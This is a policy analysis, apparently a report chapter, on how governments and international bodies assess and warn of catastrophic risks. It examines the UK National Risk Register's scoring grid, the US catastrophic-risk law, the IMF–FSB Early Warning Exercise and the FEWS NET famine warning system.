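Several organisations already cover parts of global risk. The IPCC assesses climate change, IPBES assesses nature, and the World Health Organization publishes widely on disease. UNDRR's *Our World at Risk*, the sixth edition of the UN's assessment of disaster risk, also deals with systemic risk. In 2024 the American government published its first assessment of global catastrophic risks, which a 2022 law required (The Honest Broker, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024). The Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 collection of expert essays covers five threats, from climate change to asteroids.

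None of these regularly compares all the worst dangers on the same terms for the world's governments, so a panel would have something to add. But writing its own general report on climate change would be wasteful, and if its conclusions differed from the IPCC's, governments could quote whichever they preferred. The panel should use the IPCC's findings where they exist and spend its time on questions that fall between existing bodies, such as what would happen if a volcanic eruption ruined harvests while a pandemic was keeping farm workers at home.

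### Who has time to write it?

The panel would also compete with other assessments for scientists' time. In *The future of Global Environmental Assessments*, Bennett, Reid and colleagues count more than 140 global environmental assessments since the first in 1977. They cite a review of 20 of them, which found that the number of aims and questions per assessment had grown significantly while the number of authors had hardly changed. Scientists are overburdened, and their institutions support this work less than they used to.

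Bressler and Alstott's plan would add considerably to the workload. Their illustrative list has 16 topics, eight for each working group. If the panel covered each topic once in a five-year cycle, and each summary for policymakers had 100 lines, delegates would have to vote on 1,600 lines, plus the two longer summaries at the end of the cycle. Each working group would have only five to ten staff, and all the authors would be volunteers. Unpaid work favours people whose employers can spare them, so the panel would have trouble recruiting from the poorer countries it is particularly meant to include.

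Bennett and colleagues doubt that assessments can keep improving by taking on more subjects, disciplines and kinds of knowledge. A wider scope can make them slower, shallower and harder to act on. If governments can veto each line, the text may also end up vague and understate how urgent the problem is. Independent groups can work faster and say more, but may have less expertise and less authority with governments. Bennett and colleagues would like many kinds of assessment, including narrower ones written with the businesses, local authorities and others who will use them.

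They regard the 1985 ozone assessment, which governments followed two years later with the Montreal Protocol, as arguably the high point of the traditional model. It dealt with a single, well-defined problem, and an unusually easy one, since only a few companies made most of the chemicals responsible and could develop substitutes. Even so, a new panel would have a better chance of success if it began with two or three questions that governments have to answer anyway, such as how much food to store in case a volcanic winter ruins a year's harvest.

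## National risk registers and who answers for them

A global panel could tell governments how much food to store, but no government would have to respond. A national government can put a ministry in charge of each risk, and parliament can question the minister. In Britain, successive governments have based their approach to risk on the same national assessment for more than 20 years, according to a minister's reply in a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). The system failed badly in 2020, and a public inquiry has since examined why.

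### How a risk gets onto the British register

The government keeps two versions of its assessment. Officials and local emergency planners use the classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment. The public version is the National Risk Register, whose latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites.

An extract from an earlier internal guide, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes how entries were chosen. A department that wanted to add a risk had to give its reasons and sources. A steering group from across government then asked whether the risk would have consequences that no existing entry covered, or was much more likely than an entry with similar consequences. An accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials wanted credible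 evidence that somebody had the intent and the ability, and that Britain was vulnerable. (At one point the guide converts 1 in 100,000 into 0.00001 per cent. The right figure is 0.001 per cent.)

The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely ones. Using the same rule for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one danger with the worst case for another. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks.

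Next, the department estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. Officials score the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the environment, and combine the scores into one impact score. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives these bands, with deaths and cost as examples of impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
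|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Specialists from universities, industry, charities and government then look for gaps and inconsistencies. They sit on panels with independent chairs, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). The register doesn't reproduce their comments, so outsiders can't see their objections, although they can see those of the IPCC's reviewers.

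The department that normally deals with a subject owns the risk and must make sure that someone plans for it and leads the response. In Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026), a transcript of questions in the House of Commons, the minister Angela Eagle says the assessment "embeds clear accountability" for these departments. But ownership also means departments assess risks they may have to pay to reduce. A department might prefer a mild scenario if it is short of money, or a severe one if it hopes for a bigger budget.

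A likelihood score applies only to the scenario being scored. *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency put the chance of a pandemic of flu or a new coronavirus within five years at over 25 per cent. A month later the national register put the chance of its own pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, at 5 to 25 per cent. Both figures could be right if the agency had a milder pandemic in mind. A hospital manager who saw only the percentages would probably think the government had contradicted itself.

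### What the scoring grid hides

The register plots its risks on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Each band covers values about five times as large as the band before, which lets a train crash and a pandemic fit on the same grid, but the top impact band has no upper limit.

The UK's National Risk Register gives any event that kills more than 1,000 people the highest score for deaths, 5. The 2026 edition appears to keep this scale, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" still means up to 200 deaths. A disaster that killed 10,000 people and one that killed 10 million, about one in seven of the UK population, would both score 5. If the scale continued upwards, with each level's upper limit five times the last, the first would score 6 and the second 10.

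This can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one disaster has a 10 per cent chance and would kill 2,000 people, while another has a 0.5 per cent chance and would kill 10 million. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second only 2, so the first looks like the higher priority. On average, though, the first would cause 200 deaths (0.10 × 2,000) and the second 50,000 (0.005 × 10 million).

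The lowest likelihood band is also very wide. If the old entry threshold still applies, it runs from 1 in 500 over five years down to roughly 1 in 20,000, so two risks could get the same score even if one is forty times less likely than the other.

The government estimates the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, but the chance of an attack over two, because threats from attackers change faster. It then plots both on the same grid to allow "like-for-like comparison". This can make an accident or natural hazard look more likely than an attack with the same yearly chance. For example, if a flood and a cyberattack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the flood's chance over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, which scores 4. The cyberattack's chance over two years is about 4 per cent, which scores 3.

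For the most sensitive risks, the public sees only the average score for a group of risks. That average can mislead by hiding differences between the individual scores, as the average from a divided panel can.

A grid is still a quick way to sort dozens of risks, and the register's individual entries show the uncertainty around each score. The government also plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so the exact ranking matters less than it seems. But adding a few more bands at the top, or printing the estimated deaths next to the score, would take almost no effort. A global review would need one of these changes, since nearly everything it covered would score 5 on the current scale.

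### The latest edition and the slow risks

The biggest correction in 2026 was to the rating for failure of the water supply. The 2025 register rated its impact "minor", the lowest of the five levels, and the 2026 register rates it "catastrophic". The government says further analysis found much greater effects on essential services than it had expected. The 2025 edition listed no change to this entry since 2023, so planners had presumably relied on the low rating for about three years. The government deserves credit for explaining the correction, but the case shows that a serious mistake can get past the expert panels.

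The register did better on oil. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records that in June 2026 the MP Polly Billington asked where the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz sat on it. The 2025 edition included disruption to global oil trade routes, and had raised its likelihood from the 0.2–1 per cent band to the 1–5 per cent band before the strait closed. The change was in the right direction, but that doesn't prove the new figure was accurate. The 2025 grid had about twenty risks in the 1–5 per cent band. If each had a 3 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening was about 46 per cent.

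Officials now update the classified assessment whenever they have better evidence, instead of waiting for a new edition. People without access to it must wait for the next public register.

The register leaves out slow dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. These "chronic" risks last appeared in the 2020 edition. The UK government assessed them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025), which covers 26 of them in seven themes. The division between chronic and acute risks is much like the Cascade Institute's between stresses and triggers. The government doesn't put chronic risks on the grid, because the chance that a process will happen means little once it is under way.

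Separating chronic risks from sudden emergencies makes it easy to overlook how they interact. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the infections that follow it. Departments must now show how chronic risks affect each acute risk whenever they update the assessment. A global review could copy this sensible rule.

The 2026 guide also counts eight "linked scenarios", but these seem to be variants of risks already on the list rather than combinations of different risks. For example, coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate entries. The older internal guide stated that the assessment scored only single events. Departments noted which other risks might occur at the same time, but nobody scored the combination.

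### What outside scrutiny found

A House of Lords committee examined the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It thought the government was too secretive, looked only two years ahead and paid too little attention to unlikely disasters and to how one failure causes another. It wanted a Chief Risk Officer in charge of a new office for preparedness. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Cabinet Office had asked to review its method, made similar criticisms and recommended a range of scenarios for each risk.

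The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, carried more weight because it could show what the weaknesses had led to. It found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the country had assessed and prepared for risks, a phrase an MP was still quoting in a debate two years later (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Planners had relied too much on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with the resulting deaths and illness instead of stopping the disease from spreading.

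The 2017 public register included only narrow alternatives to a flu pandemic. Its estimated death toll was between 20,000 and 750,000 for a flu pandemic, but at most about 100 for a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

The 2025 register partly defends the old approach, saying that any new airborne germ is likely to share features with flu, so a flu plan should be useful against it. This is true of some preparations, such as stocks of masks. But the 2011 flu strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so Britain had little reason to build the large testing and contact-tracing systems that it needed in 2020. The rule against listing several risks with similar consequences encourages this kind of mistake, because two diseases that fill the same number of hospital beds can still require quite different preparations.

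The Inquiry also objected to leaving an emergency that affects the whole country to one department. A health ministry formally responsible for a pandemic doesn't run the schools, the borders or the economy. The Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead in such cases, and an independent statutory body to check how well prepared the country was.

The government has acted on many of these points, though often only in part.

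| What reviewers wanted | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Look more than two years ahead | It looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still two for attacks. It has published a separate analysis of chronic risks. |
| Publish more | It has published a fuller register since 2023, but groups the most sensitive risks or leaves them out. |
| Use several scenarios | It has broadened the pandemic scenario to include all five routes of transmission. A review of the whole method will take effect from 2027. |
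| Protect vulnerable people | It gave departments new guidance in November 2025 and built a tool that estimates how many people a risk would hit especially hard. |
| Put the centre in charge of whole-country emergencies | It has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role, but departments still own the risks. |
| Have someone independent check preparedness | It has promised a series of independent panels and ran a pilot in December 2025. |

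The pandemic scenario changed fairly quickly. A later chapter of the classified assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), had already replaced the single disease with a more generic one. The general method is taking much longer to change, and if the new rules arrive in 2027, they will come about six years after the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice.

In November 2026, a second Lords committee found some of the same faults. The National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* concludes that most plans still deal with one emergency at a time. The committee's chairwoman, Baroness Coussins, gave the example of a cyberattack that causes a power cut, then stops transport and empties the shops. Nine retailers sell about 95 per cent of Britain's food, she said in The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026).

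The committee wants a Chief Resilience Officer and a cabinet minister who deals only with resilience, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The first committee asked for something similar five years earlier. The government then created the less powerful post of Head of Resilience and promised Parliament an annual statement. The Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister gave the latest statement in July 2026 (Defence Online, 2026), but the new committee would like the Prime Minister to give it. The Cabinet Office first responded that it would review the recommendations, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*.

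Parliament can therefore make ministers explain themselves but can't easily make them change course. A public inquiry has more power over evidence, since it can legally compel witnesses to appear and departments to hand over documents, but it can't impose its recommendations. The Covid-19 Inquiry therefore asked for a published reply within six months and then monitored what happened. The government replied in January 2025 and published an update on each recommendation that summer. The Inquiry didn't get everything it wanted, but anyone can now see which advice the government took.

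The main weakness of inquiries is that they come after the damage. The Inquiry's first report appeared more than four years after the first lockdown. The independent panels could expose problems sooner, provided they publish their findings.

### The American law

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of a large defence bill, required an assessment of events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide in the next 30 years. It made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, responsible for the assessment. They had to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The Act also required a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it.

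RAND wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. RAND found that human activity was changing the last four risks, while the natural rates of impacts and eruptions were not expected to change. This distinction helps show where policy can reduce the likelihood of a disaster and where it can only limit the harm.

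The American assessment gives more weight to extreme disasters than the British grid, which can't distinguish a thousand deaths from a billion. But ten years is far too long between reports on artificial intelligence or nuclear war, and it is unclear whether the plan and the exercise have followed. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a National Risk Register for threats to infrastructure, and later that year he said he wanted to phase out FEMA. The Act still names the head of FEMA as an owner of the assessment. A law can preserve a duty when governments change, but it doesn't guarantee that the responsible agency will have the staff or political support to carry it out.

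### Who could demand an answer worldwide?

No global body has Parliament's power over ministers or the Inquiry's power to demand documents. The closest recent equivalent was the panel that reviewed the world's response to Covid-19 at the request of the World Health Organization's (WHO) members. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired it. In 2021 it criticised the WHO and national governments, and concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency sooner. But it couldn't compel any government to hand over records.

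Governments could also review one another. They already do this at the UN Human Rights Council, where every UN member's human rights record is reviewed about once every five years. Other governments make recommendations, and the country under review states which ones it supports. In a similar review of risks, governments could ask each country how it had acted on earlier warnings. But a powerful country can stay away, as the United States did from its human rights review in November 2025.

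Without a treaty, a global review could address each finding to a named official and ask for a public reply within six months. The official could accept the finding, reject it with reasons, or say that somebody else is responsible. The review would publish the replies and list the officials who didn't send one. This would go further than the UN's dated commitments, which name no official and bind only the UN itself. Officials could still send vague replies, so the review should ask for a date and a measurable result, such as "enough grain for 90 days by December 2029".

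National parliaments are probably the most promising way to get real answers. If a global review found that a country had no plan for a long failure of the power grid, it could send the finding to the relevant committee in that country's parliament. The committee could then summon the minister, which the review could never do. This would work well in Britain but badly in a country whose parliament has no independence, where peer review and public replies would still be necessary.

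It is harder to assign responsibility for risks that cross borders. Britain's health ministry can be responsible for a British pandemic plan, but no ministry is responsible for the link between Gulf gas, fertiliser and Asian harvests. A global review could name a lead organisation for such a link, perhaps the FAO in this case, and list the others whose help the lead needs. The review should also ask the lead whether it has the authority and money for the job. STEER, ASRA's tool for civil servants, might help departments find these links, but using it doesn't oblige anyone to take charge of them.

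### Secrecy and openness

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of their risk assessments secret. A map of the substations whose loss would black out a country would help an attacker. Companies may stop sharing information about their weaknesses if competitors can read it, and some financial warnings are confidential because publishing them could start the panic they describe. The UK government said in the foreword to its 2023 register that it had left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

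People can't prepare for risks they don't know about. In the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, defended publishing worst cases, saying businesses, charities and councils needed them for planning. Baroness Coussins says that the government should "stop being squeamish" and that the evidence her committee heard suggests candid information would reassure the public.

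Most entries can be published in part. A hospital needs to know that it might have no running water for a week, but not how someone could break into the water company's computers. A review could publish each risk's consequences, likelihood, owner and state of preparations, and keep the method of attack secret. A few outside experts with security clearance could check the secret part and state publicly whether they agreed with the score. Each withheld passage should have a date when someone must decide again whether to release it.

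Publication alone doesn't ensure that anyone will correct a mistake. The estimate of about 100 deaths from a new infectious disease was in a public document for more than two years before Covid-19. Virologists could have read it and objected, but the government had no duty to answer them. A global review should let anyone challenge a published estimate, and require its owner to reply with evidence or change the number.

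## The IMF–FSB Early Warning Exercise: what early warning demands

Challenging a published estimate and waiting for a reply can take months. That is acceptable for a flood plan but too slow for a bank run, which can be over in days. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments asked two international bodies for earlier warnings: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to countries in trouble, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. They have run the Early Warning Exercise twice a year since 2009, and its early record shows that a correct warning can easily fail to reach the people who need it. Famine forecasters have done better at linking warnings to action, but in 2025 a single government shut down their best-known system.

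### Why the IMF missed the 2008 crisis

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines what the Fund told its members between 2004 and 2007. It assesses whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made a crash possible, not whether it had predicted the date, and finds that the IMF had mostly reassured people. In April 2007, a few months before lending between banks began to dry up, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* still forecast strong growth and said that global risks had declined.

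Some people at the IMF had seen the danger. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned a conference of central bankers that new financial products could make a crisis worse and that banks might stop lending to one another. Nobody at the IMF followed this up. The IMF's report on financial stability also mentioned many of the relevant risks, but it didn't estimate their size, and its main message was that the big banks were sound.

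The evaluators didn't think missing data was a core reason. Most staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would keep banks in order. Departments rarely exchanged information, and almost half of survey respondents in the departments covering individual countries said they seldom or never used the financial stability report. Staff also censored themselves. Several senior staff said that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and many thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the Fund's largest shareholders.

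Iceland's banks grew from about 100 per cent of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent. A member of the IMF's board said the country was essentially working like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF's 2007 report nevertheless called Iceland's prospects "enviable", and the Fund then left the country without a mission chief for about six months.

The IMF already had a system for identifying vulnerable countries, but it covered only emerging economies. Using data from September 2007, it gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme, though a system that flagged every country would have done the same. Some senior staff said the Fund had left out advanced economies because telling their governments that they were included would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 staff applied a new version to data from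 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk, but they had designed that version knowing what had happened since.

In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some advanced economies called this alarmist. By the summer the IMF was saying publicly that the crisis was under control, but the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September. The evaluators advised the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks, which would mean accepting more false alarms.

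### How the exercise works

The G20 group of large economies requested the exercise in 2008. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) says the exercise covers "tail risks", meaning unlikely but plausible events that would do great damage. Robinson's *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (2014), a background paper for the evaluation office, gives its three aims: to find weaknesses early enough for governments to correct them, to warn when a severe risk seems about to materialise, and to rank possible responses by the probability and impact of each risk.

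In its published account of the method, the IMF (2010) says the main purpose of the Early Warning Exercise is to identify vulnerabilities that predispose a system to crisis. These vulnerabilities are much like the Cascade Institute's stresses. The exercise doesn't try to predict when a crisis will happen, so by UNDRR's definition it is closer to a review than to a warning.

Analysts have to decide what counts as a crisis before they choose indicators. The IMF (2009) explained that crises in advanced economies are more likely to centre on the financial sector, while the crises that most concern the Fund as a lender leave a country short of foreign finance. It added that a sharp fall in output could matter even without a financial crisis.

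The IMF's models rate countries on indicators such as government debt, asset prices and exposure to foreign banks. Country specialists compare these ratings with their own and decide the final rating. Robinson reports that in the summer of 2013 the two ratings matched for about two-thirds of 145 countries. Where they differed, the specialists raised the rating as often as they lowered it, so they don't seem to have routinely played down the risks.

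Besides using these ratings, an IMF team collects ideas from visits to financial centres and a conference call with academics. It then settles on a few topics with the Fund's second-in-command, who presents them. The team skips the IMF's usual review process and often makes important choices late, partly to keep the presentation current. The FSB prepares a separate presentation on financial regulation.

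Ministers and central bank governors hear both presentations behind closed doors at the IMF's spring and annual meetings. Two people can attend for each seat on the committee, and staff and guests bring the number in the room to about 80. Only the lead speakers receive papers beforehand, and nobody takes formal minutes. These rules are meant to encourage frank discussion, but some participants still become defensive.

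Robinson found that ministers were keen to attend but valued the conversation with colleagues more than the warnings. Many of the senior officials who would have had to act never learned what the presenters had said. Some committee members represent several countries and didn't always brief the other countries in their group. Very few officials could name anything that had changed as a result. One governor had asked his staff to look into a risk, and one finance minister had used an idea in a speech.

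*Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (Momani and colleagues, 2013) also concluded that the exercise hadn't reached its potential, partly because the IMF and FSB gained too little from working together. In 2012 the two organisations had stopped producing an agreed list of key risks, in part because it took too much work. The IMF now says it follows up the findings in its regular monitoring of countries, which would answer one of Robinson's main criticisms.

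The IMF also left out the most extreme risks because it thought they were unlikely to produce a useful discussion. That may be true of a short meeting of ministers, but a global review could hardly leave them out.

### The warning of April 2013

After 2008 the US Federal Reserve kept interest rates very low, partly by buying bonds, and investors moved a lot of money into emerging economies in search of better returns. In early 2013 the team preparing the exercise began to ask what would happen when this policy ended. Some IMF economists, following the standard models, expected a stronger American economy to benefit everyone. Others thought markets might overreact.

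That April, the public *World Economic Outlook* said that any rise in the extra interest emerging economies paid was likely to be limited and temporary. The confidential presentation advised ministers to prepare for volatility, described what a sharp rise in American long-term interest rates could do to emerging economies, and recommended precautions. On 22 May, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke testified to Congress, and markets fell into turmoil. Interest rates in emerging economies rose much more than the standard models had predicted.

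The Fund's clearest warning was therefore correct, but it came only weeks before the event and few people heard it. Robinson thought the IMF could have published the main points of such presentations without much danger, since people outside the Fund were often already discussing the same issues.

One correct warning doesn't prove that the exercise works. A separate group of junior IMF staff had also flagged the danger in February, but only as one of 19 possible risks. The Fund had set up the group to encourage unconventional thinking, and that encouragement seems to have been necessary. In a survey that year, fewer than one in five staff at the Fund's middle professional grades agreed that employees could challenge its traditional ways of doing things.

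### How often a good alarm is wrong

Suppose a type of crisis happens in five years out of every hundred. An alarm detects 80 per cent of these crises (its hit rate) but also sounds in 10 per cent of the 95 quiet years. Over a century it will give 4 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms will be right. Because there are 19 quiet years for every crisis year, even a fairly low error rate in the quiet years produces many false alarms.

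This alarm is still useful. The chance of a crisis in a given year is 5 per cent overall, about 30 per cent when the alarm sounds, and about 1 per cent when it does not, because only one of the 86.5 years without an alarm contains a crisis.

Analysts can change the balance by moving the threshold. If the alarm sounds when bank lending grows faster than a certain rate, raising that rate means fewer false alarms but more missed crises. The middle row below is the example above, and the other figures are invented.

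| Threshold | Hit rate | Quiet years with an alarm | Crises caught, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 25% | 4.75 | 23.75 | 17% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| High | 60% | 3% | 3 | 2.85 | 51% |

The best threshold depends on the cost of false alarms and missed crises. Suppose governments take a precaution costing $1 billion every time the alarm sounds. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 7.65 alarms a century and catches one more crisis. That is worthwhile if acting in time reduces the damage from a crisis by more than $7.65 billion. Moving to the low threshold adds another 15 alarms but catches only 0.75 more crises, at $20 billion for each extra crisis caught. If early action would save $100 billion per crisis, governments should choose the low threshold, even though five in six of its alarms would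 be false.

That calculation assumes that officials keep responding to the alarms. With the low threshold, they would get roughly five false alarms for every true one, and after the third or fourth they might well stop taking precautions. Detecting more crises would then not help them.

How much weight to give each kind of mistake is partly a political decision. GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians minds officials hope* reports on a seminar at the IMF's meetings in Istanbul, where senior officials had just received the first results of the exercise. Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, said leaders had to make an explicit "social choice" between acting too early, which could harm growth, and letting a bubble grow too big. A limit on mortgages, for example, mainly hurts people trying to buy their first home, while a crash puts many others out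 of work. Analysts can calculate how many false alarms each threshold will produce, but they have no special authority to decide whose losses matter more.

It is also hard to judge an alarm from only a few crises. An alarm with a true hit rate of only 50 per cent has a nearly 19 per cent chance of catching at least four of the next five.

The problem is much worse for the rarest disasters. If the crisis came once in a thousand years and the alarm was otherwise as good as the middle one, fewer than 1 per cent of its warnings would be right. A body that warned of global catastrophes would probably be wrong almost every time. It could justify its warnings only if the precautions were cheap or the possible harm was enormous.

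### From a hunger map to a food shipment

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is the best-known system for predicting famine. The United States created it in 1985, after a famine in Ethiopia killed nearly a million people. According to NPR's *A respected U.S. famine warning system is 'currently unavailable'* (2025), President Reagan had demanded to know why nobody had warned him.

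FEWS NET's analysts study satellite images, weather, harvests, food prices and conflict. Their projections look eight months ahead and cover more than 30 countries, according to *A US-run system alerts the world to famines* (Kent, 2025). FEWS NET publishes the results as coloured maps that anyone can read.

The colours follow the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale that UN agencies, governments and charities maintain together. It has five phases, from minimal hunger to famine. An area is in famine only if at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day of hunger or related disease. A committee of independent experts reviews the evidence before the IPC confirms a famine. Confirmation comes far too late to serve as a warning, so the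 useful signal is a forecast, months earlier, that an area will reach the third or fourth phase.

Aid agencies already have staff, warehouses and lorries, and the maps help them decide where to send food. When FEWS NET forecast a major drought in Ethiopia in 2016, the United States sent a team and stored food there in advance. Dave Harden, who oversaw the system at the time, told NPR that "nobody died". That is a strong claim from someone with an interest in the system's reputation, and Ethiopia's government was also running a large programme of food and cash support for poor households. Still, the outcome was strikingly different from that of the 1980s. A minister who hears at an IMF meeting that American interest rates may jump has no comparable supplies to send.

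Ethiopia also shows how a successful warning can look like a mistake, since anyone who counted only deaths from hunger would have recorded a false alarm. Suppose governments act on the four true alarms in the middle row of the table and prevent two of the crises. The record will then show 2 true alarms and 11.5 false ones, and the share that seem right will fall from 30 per cent to 15. Famine forecasters can partly avoid this problem by checking whether the drought and the failed harvest happened even if the famine didn't. Avoiding it is harder in finance, where a bubble that regulators stopped early may look as if it was never dangerous.

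A good forecast doesn't guarantee a response. FEWS NET and others gave warnings for months before the Somali famine of 2010–12, but around a quarter of a million people still died in it. Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, welcomes FEWS NET's return after its closure in 2025, but asks whether anyone will act on its information after large cuts to aid (Emanuel, 2025, *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom*).

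### One government's decision

On 27 January 2025, the contractor that managed FEWS NET received a stop-work order from the American aid agency USAID, as part of President Trump's freeze on foreign aid. The website went offline two days later, according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Staff around the world lost their jobs, and outside researchers lost access to decades of data. According to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*, FEWS NET published only one report before work gradually resumed that summer. Many of its staff had kept working informally.

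Nobody has shown how much harm the gap did. Daniel Maxwell, who sits on the IPC's review committee, told Kent that the freeze on food aid was doing more damage at first than the loss of the forecasts. The IPC was still operating, although it published updates less often than FEWS NET had. The closure shows much more clearly how exposed FEWS NET was. It had run for 40 years, and one government stopped it within days for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

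A second problem, missing coverage of individual countries, appeared in the summer of 2026. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET had stopped updating its page on Somalia, where a worsening food crisis affected about 6.5 million people. FEWS NET also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where the United States had already cut aid, out of its August outlook on food aid. It had published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn. These gaps were harder to notice than the shutdown of the whole website, because a reader may take a missing country for one with no emergency.

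The State Department, which now controls the system, said coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who heads the charity Refugees International, thought the government didn't want to document the damage from its cuts. After he and others objected, the department said reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Whatever the motive, the same government decides how much aid to give and controls the information that would show the effects of its cuts.

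More funders would reduce the risk of closure, though perhaps not the risk of interference. If one funder pays for everything and has a 10 per cent chance of pulling out in any year, the system has the same chance of losing its whole budget. With five equal funders, each with the same chance of pulling out and deciding independently, the chance of losing more than half the budget in a year is under 1 per cent. In practice donors often cut aid at the same time, so the improvement would be smaller.

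### Where warning and review get in each other's way

A review usually gets better as more people comment on it, which is one reason the IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports. But anyone giving a warning has to stop consulting while there is still time to act. The IMF's team keeps its presentation up to date by skipping the usual review, which gives it fewer chances to catch mistakes.

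Openness creates a sharper conflict, because a public warning can cause the crisis it describes. Suppose a sound bank has lent most of its money for years at a time and can repay only 15 per cent of its deposits at short notice. If a public warning frightens customers into withdrawing 20 per cent, the bank can't pay them all. A similar run began at the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007, when customers queued outside its branches after the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support.

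A drought forecast does not affect the rain, although traders who read it may hold back grain and push up its price. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for warnings about a named bank than for warnings about a district facing hunger. Robinson similarly wanted the IMF to consider publishing more about general dangers but to keep its ratings of individual countries confidential.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting how many warnings were right and how many were false alarms. At two presentations a year, the IMF and the FSB should have given more than thirty by now. If they published each one after five years, outsiders could check it at little risk to the markets.

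Disagreement also complicates early warning. The 2011 evaluation advised the IMF to record minority views more fully in summaries of its board's discussions and to give its members a "clear, consistent message". Both are good advice, but for different readers. In April 2013, a review could usefully have told the public that IMF economists were divided and why. A central bank official deciding that week whether to build up dollar reserves needed a recommendation, with the dissent attached.

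Reviewing and warning also require different kinds of attention. A reviewer studies how a whole system works and which slow stresses are weakening it. Someone responsible for warnings has to watch a few indicators every day and know whom to call when one crosses a threshold. Warning is harder in one respect, because triggers, unlike stresses, are largely random.

### One body or two?

The best reason to combine review and warning is that people can't judge what a trigger will do unless they understand the system it hits. On the day the Strait of Hormuz closed, an analyst who had already traced how Gulf gas is used to make fertiliser for rice would have known which governments to call. Before the 2008 financial crisis, different IMF departments held much of the relevant knowledge, but nobody put it together.

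A regular publication also maintains an audience for rare warnings. De Waal told NPR that President George W. Bush used to look at the FEWS NET maps every month and ask whether the United States was preventing the next famine. An office that only warned of global catastrophes might issue no warnings for ten years, and by then its contacts would have moved on and it would probably have lost its funding.

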